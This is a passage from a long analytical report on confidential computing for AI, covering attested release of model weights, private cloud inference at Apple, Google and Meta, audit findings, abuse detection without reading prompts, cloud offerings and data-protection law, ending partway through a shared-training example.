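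In the statements described here, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not name any production model whose weights are released only to attested machines. They may use the method without announcing it, since companies keep many security details secret. In an undated talk, *Security*, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few were starting on SL4, the lowest level at which RAND calls for confidential computing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such systems could also keep weights encrypted outside the TEE.

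In 2026, Anthropic added goals for physical and platform security to its safety roadmap as it expanded its own data centres and its use of bare-metal servers. Where Anthropic operates the data centre itself, attested key release would mainly protect the weights from its own staff and intruders rather than from a cloud company.

### Which thefts it hinders

Attested key release works best against storage administrators and against intruders who have broken into the host. An administrator can copy the encrypted weights, but the key service won't release the key to an ordinary server. An intruder would have to defeat the TEE, which takes more skill and may need a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed.

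Attested key release is more appealing, but less reliable, when the weights are in someone else's building. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing to developers who want to run proprietary models on infrastructure that other organisations operate. Jang points out that US policy now encourages companies to export complete AI systems to allied countries, where local staff, data-centre operators or governments might try to take the weights.

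Attested key release forces people who want the decrypted model to break the TEE instead of simply copying the model, but having the server and plenty of time helps them. They could use DDRop to forge an attestation report and get the key from the owner's key service. A contract and the effort involved may be enough to deter a customer from stealing a specialised commercial model, but a frontier model needs much stronger protection in a country whose government wants to steal it.

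### Thefts that pass every check

An engineer could add a few lines to the inference program that send the weights elsewhere. If the reviewers miss them, the owner will approve the new measurement, and the key service will give the program the key. Someone who takes over the build server could insert the same lines after the review. Reproducible builds help with the second case, because other people can build the program from the reviewed code and compare the results. A thief who steals the keys that sign the policy doesn't need to change the program.

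Staff who train or study a model often need more access than an inference server does. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights. Training usually leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights, unless it also runs in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted version is ready, but researchers may still need it.

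Attested key release does not block every way to steal weights. RAND lists 38, including bribery, extortion and finding a less secure copy. Attested key release also does not stop customers from training a rival model on the original's answers, or protect the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of these methods are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation.

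Attested key release can still be defended against these objections because it reduces the number of people and systems that can reach the weights. OpenAI makes part of this case when it describes encryption up to the GPU as an extra layer of defence if someone compromises the host or storage. Storage administrators, backup operators and network engineers could no longer take a usable copy on their own. The owner could then concentrate on the people who approve code, edit the policy and run the key service.

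RAND's experts disagreed about how small the group with access to the weights needs to be. Some wanted it in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Attested key release can help enforce limits like these, but only for encrypted copies that need a key from the service. A thief could take the same weights from an unencrypted checkpoint on a research cluster without any attestation.

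## Private cloud inference for consumer AI features

Attested key release protects a model's owner from the company that runs the servers. Apple, Google and Meta use similar methods to prevent themselves from accessing users' prompts. Their AI features read private emails, messages and screen contents, and some need a model too large to run on a phone. A phone user can't commission a code review, so the phone has to check the server, and outsiders need a way to see which servers it accepts.

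### One request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024, on servers with its own chips. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs to see how requests reach it. If a user asks for a summary of a long email from a doctor, the request goes like this:

1. The phone has already proved to Apple that it may use PCC and received a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens.
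2. The phone decides whether its own model can do the job. Proofreading stays on the phone, while summaries go to PCC.
3. The phone checks the server's attestation and refuses software that is missing from Apple's public log.
4. It encrypts the email and the long-lived token for the approved server, and attaches a one-time token that Apple's gateway can read.
5. A relay run by another company forwards the request. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the email, and Apple never receives the address.
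6. The gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request on.
7. The server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns an encrypted summary and deletes the email.

The tokens let Apple ration a free service without learning who sent a request. Apple signs them blind. The phone hides the token *m* behind a random number *r*, Apple signs the result with its private exponent *d*, and the phone divides by *r*:

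(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r mod n

With toy values of n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, Apple receives 7 and returns 28. The phone halves this to get 14, which is a valid signature because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, Apple can confirm its signature but has never seen either number before.

Deletion has no such mathematical guarantee. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what it has read, so the user depends on the server's software to do so. Apple's design gives its staff no privileged login to a running server, and Apple publishes the software images so that researchers can look for code that keeps data.

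The researchers found that Apple's servers checked tokens less strictly than its documentation and source code suggested. They could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and the servers accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out. These flaws let people use more of the service than Apple intended, but they don't expose an email.

Another finding is that each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lived token and a random salt, so anyone who has all three can link requests from one device. Because only the server that handles the request receives them, unlinkability also depends on that server's software. Apple acknowledged the reports but changed only its documentation.

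Users get no notice when a request leaves the phone and can't restrict Apple Intelligence to local models. In tests by Dittmar and colleagues, Mail's automatic previews ran locally and only its separate summary and reply features used the cloud. These results contradict their statement that switching on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC.

### Where Siri's newer models run

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that the next Apple models would build on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). *Apple says its AI is still private* reports that the general model, AFM 3 Cloud, and the image generator, ADM 3 Cloud, run on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, while AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles complex reasoning and tasks that require other software, runs on NVIDIA GPUs at Google.

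The Next Web reports that the Google-hosted model has 1.2 trillion weights and runs on Blackwell B200 GPUs. Even at one byte each, the weights take up 1.2 TB, far more than one GPU can hold, so activations have to cross NVLink.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the other hardware as Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. It also explains that Apple, unusually, counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and applies the same rules to it as to its own code, including publication and no privileged access. A hypervisor modified to single-step through a guest should therefore fail attestation or appear in the public record.

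Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. It requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to impersonate a server. But if the second vendor is Google, then Google controls one of the two roots of trust as well as the building. These measures make DDRop-style attacks harder for a technician to carry out than for Google.

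In June, Apple said the Google-hosted system would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview, and promised to publish an updated security guide later in the year. Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests in March, so their results apply to the older system.

### How Google's and Meta's systems differ

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. TechInformed lists its first uses as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries in the Recorder app. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025) describes Private Processing as a way to summarise unread messages and suggest replies.

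| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips, plus Intel TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell at Google | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 |
| Who verifies the server's attestation | The phone | Google's own systems | The phone |
| Relay | Outside company | Cloudflare and Fastly | Outside company |
| Public log | Software images, with a hardware ledger for the machines at Google | Hashes of server programs | Software and model weights, in a log hosted by Cloudflare |
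| Outside review | Independent researchers, Ernst & Young | NCC Group | NCC Group, Trail of Bits |

Google's system runs the model on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says its "hardened TPU platform" has properties comparable to those of a TEE. This claim is weaker than NVIDIA's and is consistent with the Google representative's remark a month earlier that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google allows only attested programs on these machines, removes remote logins and relies on its physical security.

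Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), who reviewed Google's system for the security firm NCC Group, explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that Google also verifies its own attestation. The phone encrypts its data to a public key built into its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key and uses it only for servers that have a token from Borg Prime, Google's central job scheduler. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone could not detect it if Google made Borg Prime approve a server that copied prompts.

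Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs and could build a leak into them. They are right about the chips, but that is a poor reason to leave the software checks to Google too. If the phone verified the servers itself, a dishonest Google would have to tamper with hardware instead of issuing a false token.

Meta buys its chips from AMD and NVIDIA. The WhatsApp app checks each server against the Cloudflare log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, still lists H100 GPUs, which do not encrypt traffic between them when a model needs several. The white paper also covers web search, which sends a query outside the TEE.

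On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with its assistant, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) notes that ordinary chats with Meta AI are readable on Meta's servers, even inside WhatsApp. In August, Meta's launch page still described Incognito Chat as rolling out over the coming months.

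### Public logs of server software

Attestation lets a phone verify which software a server is running but not what that software does, so verifiable transparency adds a public log. The company publishes the hash of every release in the log, phones send data only to servers running a listed release, and researchers inspect the corresponding software.

The log has to be append-only, so that the company can't remove an embarrassing entry. Cloudflare describes a common structure, a tree of hashes, which WhatsApp uses for its users' encryption keys:

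parent = Hash(left child ‖ right child)

The hash at the top of the tree depends on every entry, so changing an old entry changes the top hash. In a log of 1,024 releases, a server can prove that its release is included by supplying ten hashes, one for each level below the top. The phone combines them with the release's hash and checks that the result matches the top hash.

A dishonest log operator could show one tree to a targeted user and another to everyone else. NCC Group (2024) found a weakness of this kind, called a split view, in a different WhatsApp system. An outside auditor can prevent split views by signing only one top hash for each version of the log, if phones require the signature.

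Even a properly run log only helps people detect a bad release after it is published. Suppose a court orders a company to copy certain prompts, and the company publishes a release on Monday that does so. The release is signed and logged, so phones accept it at once. If a researcher finds the added code on Friday, the company has already collected four days of those prompts. The company can't hide the release afterwards or give it to one user in secret, which may be enough to deter a company that cares about its reputation. Phones could wait a week before accepting new releases, to give researchers time to inspect them, but this would also delay urgent security fixes by a week.

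Detecting a hidden change also depends on what researchers can inspect. Reproducible builds would let anyone check a logged hash against public source code. Apple publishes some source code and the finished images. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual environment Apple provides for running the images and the rewards it offers for finding flaws. But Dittmar and colleagues could not reproduce the builds, and Apple had stripped the images of the labels that make compiled code easier to read, so finding such a change would take skilled work.

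Outsiders could verify less with Google's log at launch, because it contained hashes of programs they could not download. Only auditors with access to Google's internal systems could match a hash to its code. Google planned to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence and to make more of the code available.

TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's log in May. Thirty were still at their first version, and the other ten had never started. Researchers can't detect a bad release from a log that isn't updated, but this doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

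Smaller services can copy the approach without designing it from scratch. InfoQ (2025) points developers to OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private inference. A small provider that runs a public model on public code can let customers check more than Apple lets them, though fewer researchers may do the checking.

### Proving which model answered

A program can pass attestation and then load a different model from the one the company advertises. To rule this out, the service can publish a hash of the weights and have the attested program load only weights that match it. The phone's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE running this program, so the answer must come from a program that makes this check.

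Meta logs its model weights in this way. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed log proofs for Meta's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Because Meta's system can combine several models in one reply, the proof shows only that the reply came from an approved set of models, unless the reply also identifies which ones produced it.

If the weights are public, anyone can download them and compute the same hash. If they are secret, the hash shows only that the service is using the same file as before. A compressed model that costs less to run would have an equally valid hash, and so would one trained to favour certain products.

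A trusted auditor could examine the secret weights and vouch for their hash. Alternatively, a public test program could run inside the TEE and sign the model's score together with the hash. Customers would learn how well that exact model scored without seeing the weights, but the company could have trained the model on the test.

Outsiders can also try to recognise a model by its behaviour. Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected requests to PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results, which suggests that Apple hadn't changed the model. They also gave 31 moral dilemmas to Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The four disagreed on 14 of them, which the researchers took as support for Apple's claim to have trained its own model. The disagreement is weak evidence, because further training or different instructions can change such answers without changing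 the underlying model.

Apple's model scored lower on a standard knowledge test than Apple had reported, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a different model, different settings or a different version of the test.

### What the audits found

Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, classing eight as high severity and 12 as informational. heise online's *Writing Help* adds these to 21 from NCC Group and counts all 49 as vulnerabilities, which overstates the danger.

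Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the flaws, and each would have let an attacker pass attestation:

- The server loaded some settings after the chip had measured its software. A malicious insider could use them to add code that recorded messages.
- The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A hypervisor could invent a device in those tables and give it access to the guest's memory.
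- The app believed the firmware version in the attestation report and didn't compare it with AMD's certificate, so old firmware could claim to be new.
- Reports contained nothing fresh from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE could reuse its report and keys indefinitely on a fake server.

A public log would not have helped in the first two cases because the logged image was genuine. Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It explained why it did not fix the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity.

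Two of the repairs have since proved incomplete. Meta added a value from the phone to each report, which stops simple replay attacks but not relay attacks on attested TLS. It also began checking firmware versions against AMD's certificates, but those certificates are unreliable for Milan chips because Milan's root seed has been extracted. Meta now publishes the identities of its approved servers, which should help protect against a forged machine elsewhere, but not against Meta itself.

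Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on Google's system and reported 11 findings, of which three were medium risk and none was higher. The main privacy finding was that a phone contacts Google's token server shortly before it sends a request, so Google could match the two events despite the relay if few people are using the service. Google replied that heavy traffic hides the match. But the system doesn't pad messages to a standard size, so someone who regularly sends unusually large documents would be easier to pick out.

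The audit of Meta's system reported eight high-severity findings, several of which concerned the AMD virtual machine. Google's audit excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps, so Meta's findings don't show that Google's system is safer. To check that crashes don't save user data, Google's auditors had to watch a Google employee's shared screen.

Apple relies more on outside researchers, but it also publishes a yearly assurance report. For the latest one, Ernst & Young examined Apple's formal statement about its controls over the system that provisions PCC (Apple, 2026). The statement covers May 2025 to April 2026. Such a report covers company procedures, so it cannot replace inspecting the code.

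### Detecting abuse without reading prompts

AI companies normally look for misuse by scanning conversations and having staff review suspicious ones. A provider that can't read prompts can't use these methods to detect misuse involving weapons, fraud or child abuse. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when its own company can't see what users asked.

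The loss also affects people whom the model harms. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports that lawsuits against OpenAI have relied on stored chat logs, and that a teenager died after ChatGPT wrongly answered a question about combining two drugs. Google keeps even temporary chats for up to three days, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30. If a system deletes everything, a family might never learn what the model wrote.

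A provider has several partial substitutes:

| Method | Privacy objection | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the TEE that can only refuse | The company can widen the banned topics | Harmful tasks split into innocent requests |
| Classifier in the TEE that reports users | False alarms expose private conversations | Anything the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Aggregate statistics | Repeated counts can reveal small groups | Individual offenders |
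| Account limits | Tokens can become a way to track people | Harm that needs only a few requests |
| Checks on the device | The phone inspects its owner's private data | Users who modify their devices |
| User reports | Reports may include other people's messages | Users who want the harmful answer |

Google and Meta run classifiers inside their protected systems. Google's "AI Safety Modules" filter answers for policy violations and copyrighted material. Meta's audit covered a second language model, Output Guard. Meta also hides the amount of traffic to its classifiers, because message size could otherwise reveal a classifier's result.

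A classifier that reports users can do far more damage by mistake than one that only refuses requests, which denies an innocent user one answer. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, 100 of them are dangerous, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would report 90 dangerous requests and about 100,000 innocent ones. Staff could sort them only by reading them, which would break the promise that nobody can read users' requests. Reports to the police would make mistakes even more serious, and the company would have to undo its anonymous routing to attach a name.

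The case for reporting is strongest for child abuse and mass-casualty weapons, where a refusal may only send the offender to another model. A narrow classifier could require several strong signals before releasing anything, and the public log would let researchers see its rules. But publishing the rules would help offenders test their prompts against them, and a government could demand that the company add political topics to what it reports.

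Aggregate statistics avoid naming anyone. Google says that analytics on Private AI Compute can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals. In its basic form, it guarantees:

P(result with one user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

With ε = 0.1, including any one person makes a given result at most about 10.5% more likely. If each user adds at most one to the count, a standard method of adding noise gives an average error of ten. The company could still see refusals for fraud rise from 5,000 a day to 8,000, but the noise would hide a single request for a nerve agent. The statistics also wouldn't include the prompts, which engineers need in order to understand a new kind of misuse.

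Account limits work even when the provider can't read requests. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day on PCC, and that 400 consecutive requests in a day could disable the token for one to two months. Such limits hinder bulk fraud but not someone who needs only ten good answers about a weapon. They were also easy to extend, since one device could obtain six long-lived tokens in a row.

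Apple includes the long-lived token in each encrypted request so that it can act against abuse in the future, though it says it doesn't yet use the token this way. A server could block the token without learning the user's name. But if the server kept a record of the token, it could also link that user's requests. The missing signature check could also let an abuser alter the token to escape the block.

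Checks on the device keep the decision away from the company's servers, but people object to a phone that searches its owner's data for someone else. In 2021 Apple proposed scanning iPhone photos for known child-abuse images, and it abandoned the plan the next year. These checks also fail against anyone who controls the device. Dittmar and colleagues switched off two protections on a Mac and wrote a chat program that sent requests straight to PCC, which Apple reserves for its own apps.

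User reports work best when the user is the victim, for instance of dangerous medical advice. The TEE could sign each answer so that the company could tell real transcripts from invented ones, although the signature would also make a leaked conversation harder to deny. But in Incognito Chat, closing the app ends the session and removes its context, so a user has to save a harmful answer before realising that it matters. An encrypted history on the user's device would preserve the evidence without giving it to Meta, but anyone who later unlocked the phone could read it.

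Deleting everything after each session makes misuse especially hard to catch when it is spread over time or split across requests. Google's relay is designed so that nobody can tell whether two requests came from the same person, and a classifier that checks one request at a time can't detect a weapons project spread over 50 requests. This matters little for a tool that summarises emails, where refusals and anonymous usage limits are probably enough. A private chatbot with a highly capable model needs more, such as a memory inside the TEE that lets the classifier compare a user's recent requests, but that would mean keeping data these services promise to delete.

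## Cloud services, adoption and legal requirements

Apple, Google and Meta could afford to design their own private inference systems. A hospital or a bank would normally rent confidential machines from a cloud company or buy a finished service from a model developer.

### What the three largest clouds offer

| Offer | Hardware | Where | Status | Who checks attestation | Whom the customer trusts |
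|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | AMD SEV-SNP, one H100 | Four regions | Generally available since September 2024 | Microsoft or the customer | AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft's paravisor |
| Azure Confidential Bare Metal | NVIDIA Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs | Demonstration only | Technology preview, November 2026 | A local verifier | NVIDIA |
| Google A3 High | Intel TDX, one H100 | Three zones | Generally available since July 2025 | Google, Intel or the customer | Intel, NVIDIA and Google's guest firmware |
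| Google G4 | AMD SEV, one RTX PRO 6000 | 36 zones | Preview from June 2026 | Google | AMD, NVIDIA and Google's hypervisor |
| AWS instance attestation | Amazon's Nitro System, including GPU and AI-chip machines | All commercial regions | Generally available since September 2025 | Amazon's key service or the customer | Amazon |

Microsoft was the first of the three to sell a confidential GPU machine, which *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommended for small and medium-sized models. Two years later, Microsoft's documentation still listed no other confidential GPU family.

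Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes a preview of Confidential Bare Metal, which doesn't use a confidential virtual machine, on the Vera Rubin NVL72. The demonstration used one node with four of the rack's 72 GPUs, enough for a model with 397 billion weights, so it didn't test protection across the whole rack.

Google's two machines offer different levels of protection. The H100 machine uses TDX, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists it in only three zones. The G4 is available in 36 zones, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) promotes it as confidential AI "at global scale". But Google Cloud's release notes show that the G4 uses plain AMD SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's defence against a hypervisor that swaps or replays pages, so it protects reasonably well against other tenants but poorly against a malicious Google.

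Each of Google's confidential GPU machines has one GPU, and customers can't join the machines into clusters. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes per weight is too large to fit on one. Apple's model runs across many Blackwell GPUs at Google, so a very large customer can evidently negotiate for more than Google offers publicly.

AWS's protections require customers to trust Amazon. AWS says that its Nitro System prevents its staff from accessing a customer's machine or the data sent to a GPU, and that this protection is always on. Since September 2025, customers have also been able to check which software a machine started and release keys only to machines that pass (AWS, 2025). Amazon signs the result of this check, as it does for Nitro Enclaves. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, two of the measurements, which would normally cover the first code to run, are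 constant so that Amazon can update that code.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) supports Amazon's case with a 2023 review by NCC Group, a commitment in the service terms, and 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that isolates virtual machines. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) says the proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct. The engine became available on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, so customers can't assume that it covers GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors.

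A proof like this is strong evidence against bugs, which have caused most of the published failures of SEV-SNP, but it doesn't show what Amazon would do under a court order, because Amazon could install a different hypervisor. Customers who trust Amazon get a much wider choice of hardware. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced full Vera Rubin racks on AWS two weeks after Microsoft's four-GPU demonstration.

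### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian model developer, launched an encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated copy of a Cohere model. The encrypted version runs that copy in a CVM that uses TDX or SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

Cohere's launch followed two disputes over customer data at other AI companies. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) relays reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. In the other dispute, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem. In both cases, customers had no way to check what the provider had seen or kept.

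Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read prompts or responses. It does not promise to hide when a customer sends requests, how long the requests are or which model they go to. Its promise also excludes physical attacks such as invasive chip probing, and the operator can still stop the service.

According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a Cohere program on the customer's side verifies AMD attestation reports, while Intel Trust Authority verifies TDX reports. Kerner found it unclear whether checks happen once at start-up or with every request. For TDX, Cohere accepts Intel's signed results for only a few minutes before refreshing them, so checks recur, but not with every request.

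Auditors can check less than the marketing suggests. Customers can check the attestation policies with open-source tools, but at launch Cohere had promised to publish the software that serves the model and had not yet done so. Until Cohere publishes it, outsiders can't confirm that the software keeps no logs. Data retention was also the issue in the Anthropic dispute.

Cohere's own statements also differ on the product's release status and pricing. A Cohere director told Kerner that it was live at no extra cost, while Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, from August, described a beta with separate pricing. The later statement probably reflects a change at launch.

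### Gemini in the customer's own building

Some organisations can't send their data to any outside service. Google Distributed Cloud lets them run Gemini on servers in their own data centres. Google Cloud quotes NVIDIA on using confidential computing with Dell's eight-GPU B200 systems. Dell says the model and the data stay encrypted as they move from system memory to GPU memory.

Here the customer is the operator, and Google needs to protect its model weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how such deployments divide control and access. The model provider defines the approved program and the policy for its keys but cannot access the customer's data stores or logs. The customer, who never sees the weights, decides what data goes in and what the system may record.

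A repost on longform.social quotes an executive of Cirrascale, a cloud company that promotes these installations, as saying that Gemini is held only in memory and disappears if someone tampers with the machine. This claim is second-hand and comes from a seller. If it is accurate, a thief who carries off a server would not get the model, but a patient customer with an interposer would be harder to stop. A site with no internet connection would also need a protected way to reload the model after a power cut.

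### Who uses it

The best evidence of adoption is a named service in daily use, and the consumer systems of Apple, Google and Meta are the largest examples. There is little such evidence for business customers. Lugani and Narjala name six organisations in Google's June 2026 announcement. One is Apple, and two others, Super Protocol and Duality, sell confidential computing products themselves. A fourth, India's Sahamati, praises the technology's potential without describing a running service. The remaining two are Vertebrae, which processes recordings of work discussions, and Symphony, which serves financial institutions. A Symphony vice-president said that moving such customers to the cloud "would have been impossible" without confidential computing.

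Product launches are weaker evidence of adoption. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, lists Cohere and five other software partners for a system that runs proprietary models in customers' data centres. These partners hope to sell something, so the list shows supply but is little evidence of demand.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon don't report revenue from confidential computing separately, so estimates of its adoption have come from surveys. The research firm IDC questioned more than 600 IT leaders for a 2025 study and found that 18% used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell the technology, commissioned that study and a 2021 forecast from Everest Group, which put the market at up to $54 billion in 2026. The 18% is plausible if it includes any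 use at all, such as a single enclave that protects a key, but it doesn't measure how many companies run AI models this way.

### Why uptake is slow

Confidential GPUs are scarce. According to *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, Google Cloud offers confidential H100s only as spot machines, which it can take back at short notice, or as flex-start machines, which start when capacity becomes free. Customers can't reserve one. A hospital could use such a machine to summarise old records overnight, but not to run a service that doctors rely on all day.

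Confidential machines are also harder to maintain. Google's SEV-SNP and TDX machines don't support the standard Linux tool for saving memory after a crash, so engineers have to work from console logs. Attestation can also break after routine updates. In June 2025, two Linux versions lost remote attestation on Google's machines, and that October a firmware update changed the format of AMD's attestation reports, which could make customers' own verifiers fail. In the IDC study, 84% of respondents called validating attestation an obstacle.

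The surcharge is small and good software removes most of the slowdown, so adoption mainly takes engineers' time. It is less clear how many customers would commit that time. A buyer that already trusts Microsoft with its email may see little reason to distrust it with prompts, unless a law or a regulator provides one.

### Encryption in use under the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption as an example. It doesn't distinguish between data on disk, on a network and in use, so a TEE can count as a safeguard. In its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, Britain's data protection regulator lists TEEs as a way to support security and warns about side channels.

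Security is only one of the GDPR's requirements. The hospital still needs a legal basis for using the records, a contract with the cloud company and a limit on how long anyone keeps the data. A program that stored every prompt for ten years could break the law even if it ran in a perfectly secure TEE. Cohere says only that its product supports the GDPR's principles.

A cloud company might argue that it doesn't process personal data if it can't read any. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about written comments sent to a consultancy, that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. The argument is weaker for an operator who owns the server and could attack its memory.

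The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. Where a foreign government's surveillance powers are excessive, the exporter has to add compensating safeguards. In its 2021 recommendations, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted encryption as a safeguard for stored data if the key stays with the exporter or someone trusted in Europe. The Board could not envisage an effective technical measure for cloud services that need readable data, but it did not rule out that future technology might provide one.

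Confidential computing falls between those two cases. Its supporters can argue that only the chip ever handles plaintext. The objection is that the chip and the key inside it are in the foreign country, and the Board expects encryption to withstand that country's authorities. TEE.fail and DDRop strengthen this objection. The issue is less pressing for US companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Transfers to them need no extra safeguards while the EU's 2023 decision approving the framework stands, but courts struck down both of the framework's predecessors.

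### The US CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data within a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the provider stores it, including in Europe. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they hold. If a cloud company has only ciphertext, that is all it can hand over, so confidential computing makes a practical difference to an ordinary request for a customer's files.

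Confidential computing offers less protection against an order for active help than against an order to disclose data. A government could ask the cloud company to attack the server, or ask a chip vendor to sign false firmware, though courts haven't settled the limits of such orders. Customers should therefore treat the technology as a way to reduce what a provider can disclose. They still have to state in their legal analysis that the provider is subject to US law.

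### Rules for banks and hospitals

EU financial law comes closest to requiring confidential computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules require an encryption policy that covers data in use "where necessary". A firm that can't encrypt data in use has to process it in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A TEE fits either description, but a well-isolated ordinary server might too, so DORA doesn't make confidential computing compulsory. DORA also requires firms to plan for leaving a supplier that fails, which encryption doesn't help with.

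According to guidance from the US health department, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records is a "business associate" under HIPAA, the main health privacy law, even if it doesn't have the key. It therefore needs a contract with the hospital and has its own security duties. The same reasoning would apply to a company that runs a CVM it can't read.

The European Health Data Space will let researchers use patient records only in "secure processing environments", with most of these rules applying from 2029. The law specifies controls on access and on what leaves the environment. A TEE could enforce some of these controls, but the term "secure processing environment" covers much more than a chip feature.

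### Can a foreign cloud be sovereign?

European governments want to use American cloud services without depending on American companies or courts. Vendors present confidential computing as part of the solution. The customer holds the keys, releases them only to attested machines, and can then rent GPUs that no European company could supply in the same quantity. Microsoft is also bringing its cloud services onto customers' premises. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines became generally available in November on Azure Local, Microsoft's on-premises platform.

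Critics object that the chips, their firmware and the keys that sign attestation reports remain American. SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those who doubt that confidential computing provides real digital sovereignty. Its French counterpart, ANSSI, is similarly cautious. France's SecNumCloud certificate for trusted clouds limits foreign ownership of the provider and requires protection from non-European law, which no processor feature can supply. Even Microsoft says confidential computing works "alongside residency, jurisdiction, and operational governance".

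The reply is weaker than it seems, because a European cloud company buys the same chips. Changing the operator still matters, because a forged attestation key is useful only to someone who can also reach the customer's machine or its network traffic. The US government has legal power over both the chip vendor and an American operator. If the operator is European, the US government could still compel the vendor but would need another way to reach the machine or its traffic. A government office that fears foreign court orders is therefore safer using confidential computing on a European-run server than on an American-run one. The US government also can't order the European operator to switch off the service.

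## Shared training and decentralised networks

Shared training projects and blockchain-based compute networks both use TEEs as a substitute for a party that everyone trusts. Hospitals that train a model together have to keep their records from each other as well as from any cloud company whose servers they rent, and they may not agree on an outside company to hold all the data. Blockchain-based networks have a similar problem because they can send people's prompts to strangers' machines.

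### Three hospitals and a developer

Suppose three hospitals want to train a model that finds tumours in scans, starting from a developer's proprietary model. No hospital may see another's scans, the developer may not see any, and the hospitals may not see the starting weights. They could proceed like this:

1. The four parties agree on a training program, its settings and who will receive the result. Each party reviews the source code, builds it and checks that it gets the same hash.
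2. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key, and the developer encrypts the starting weights.
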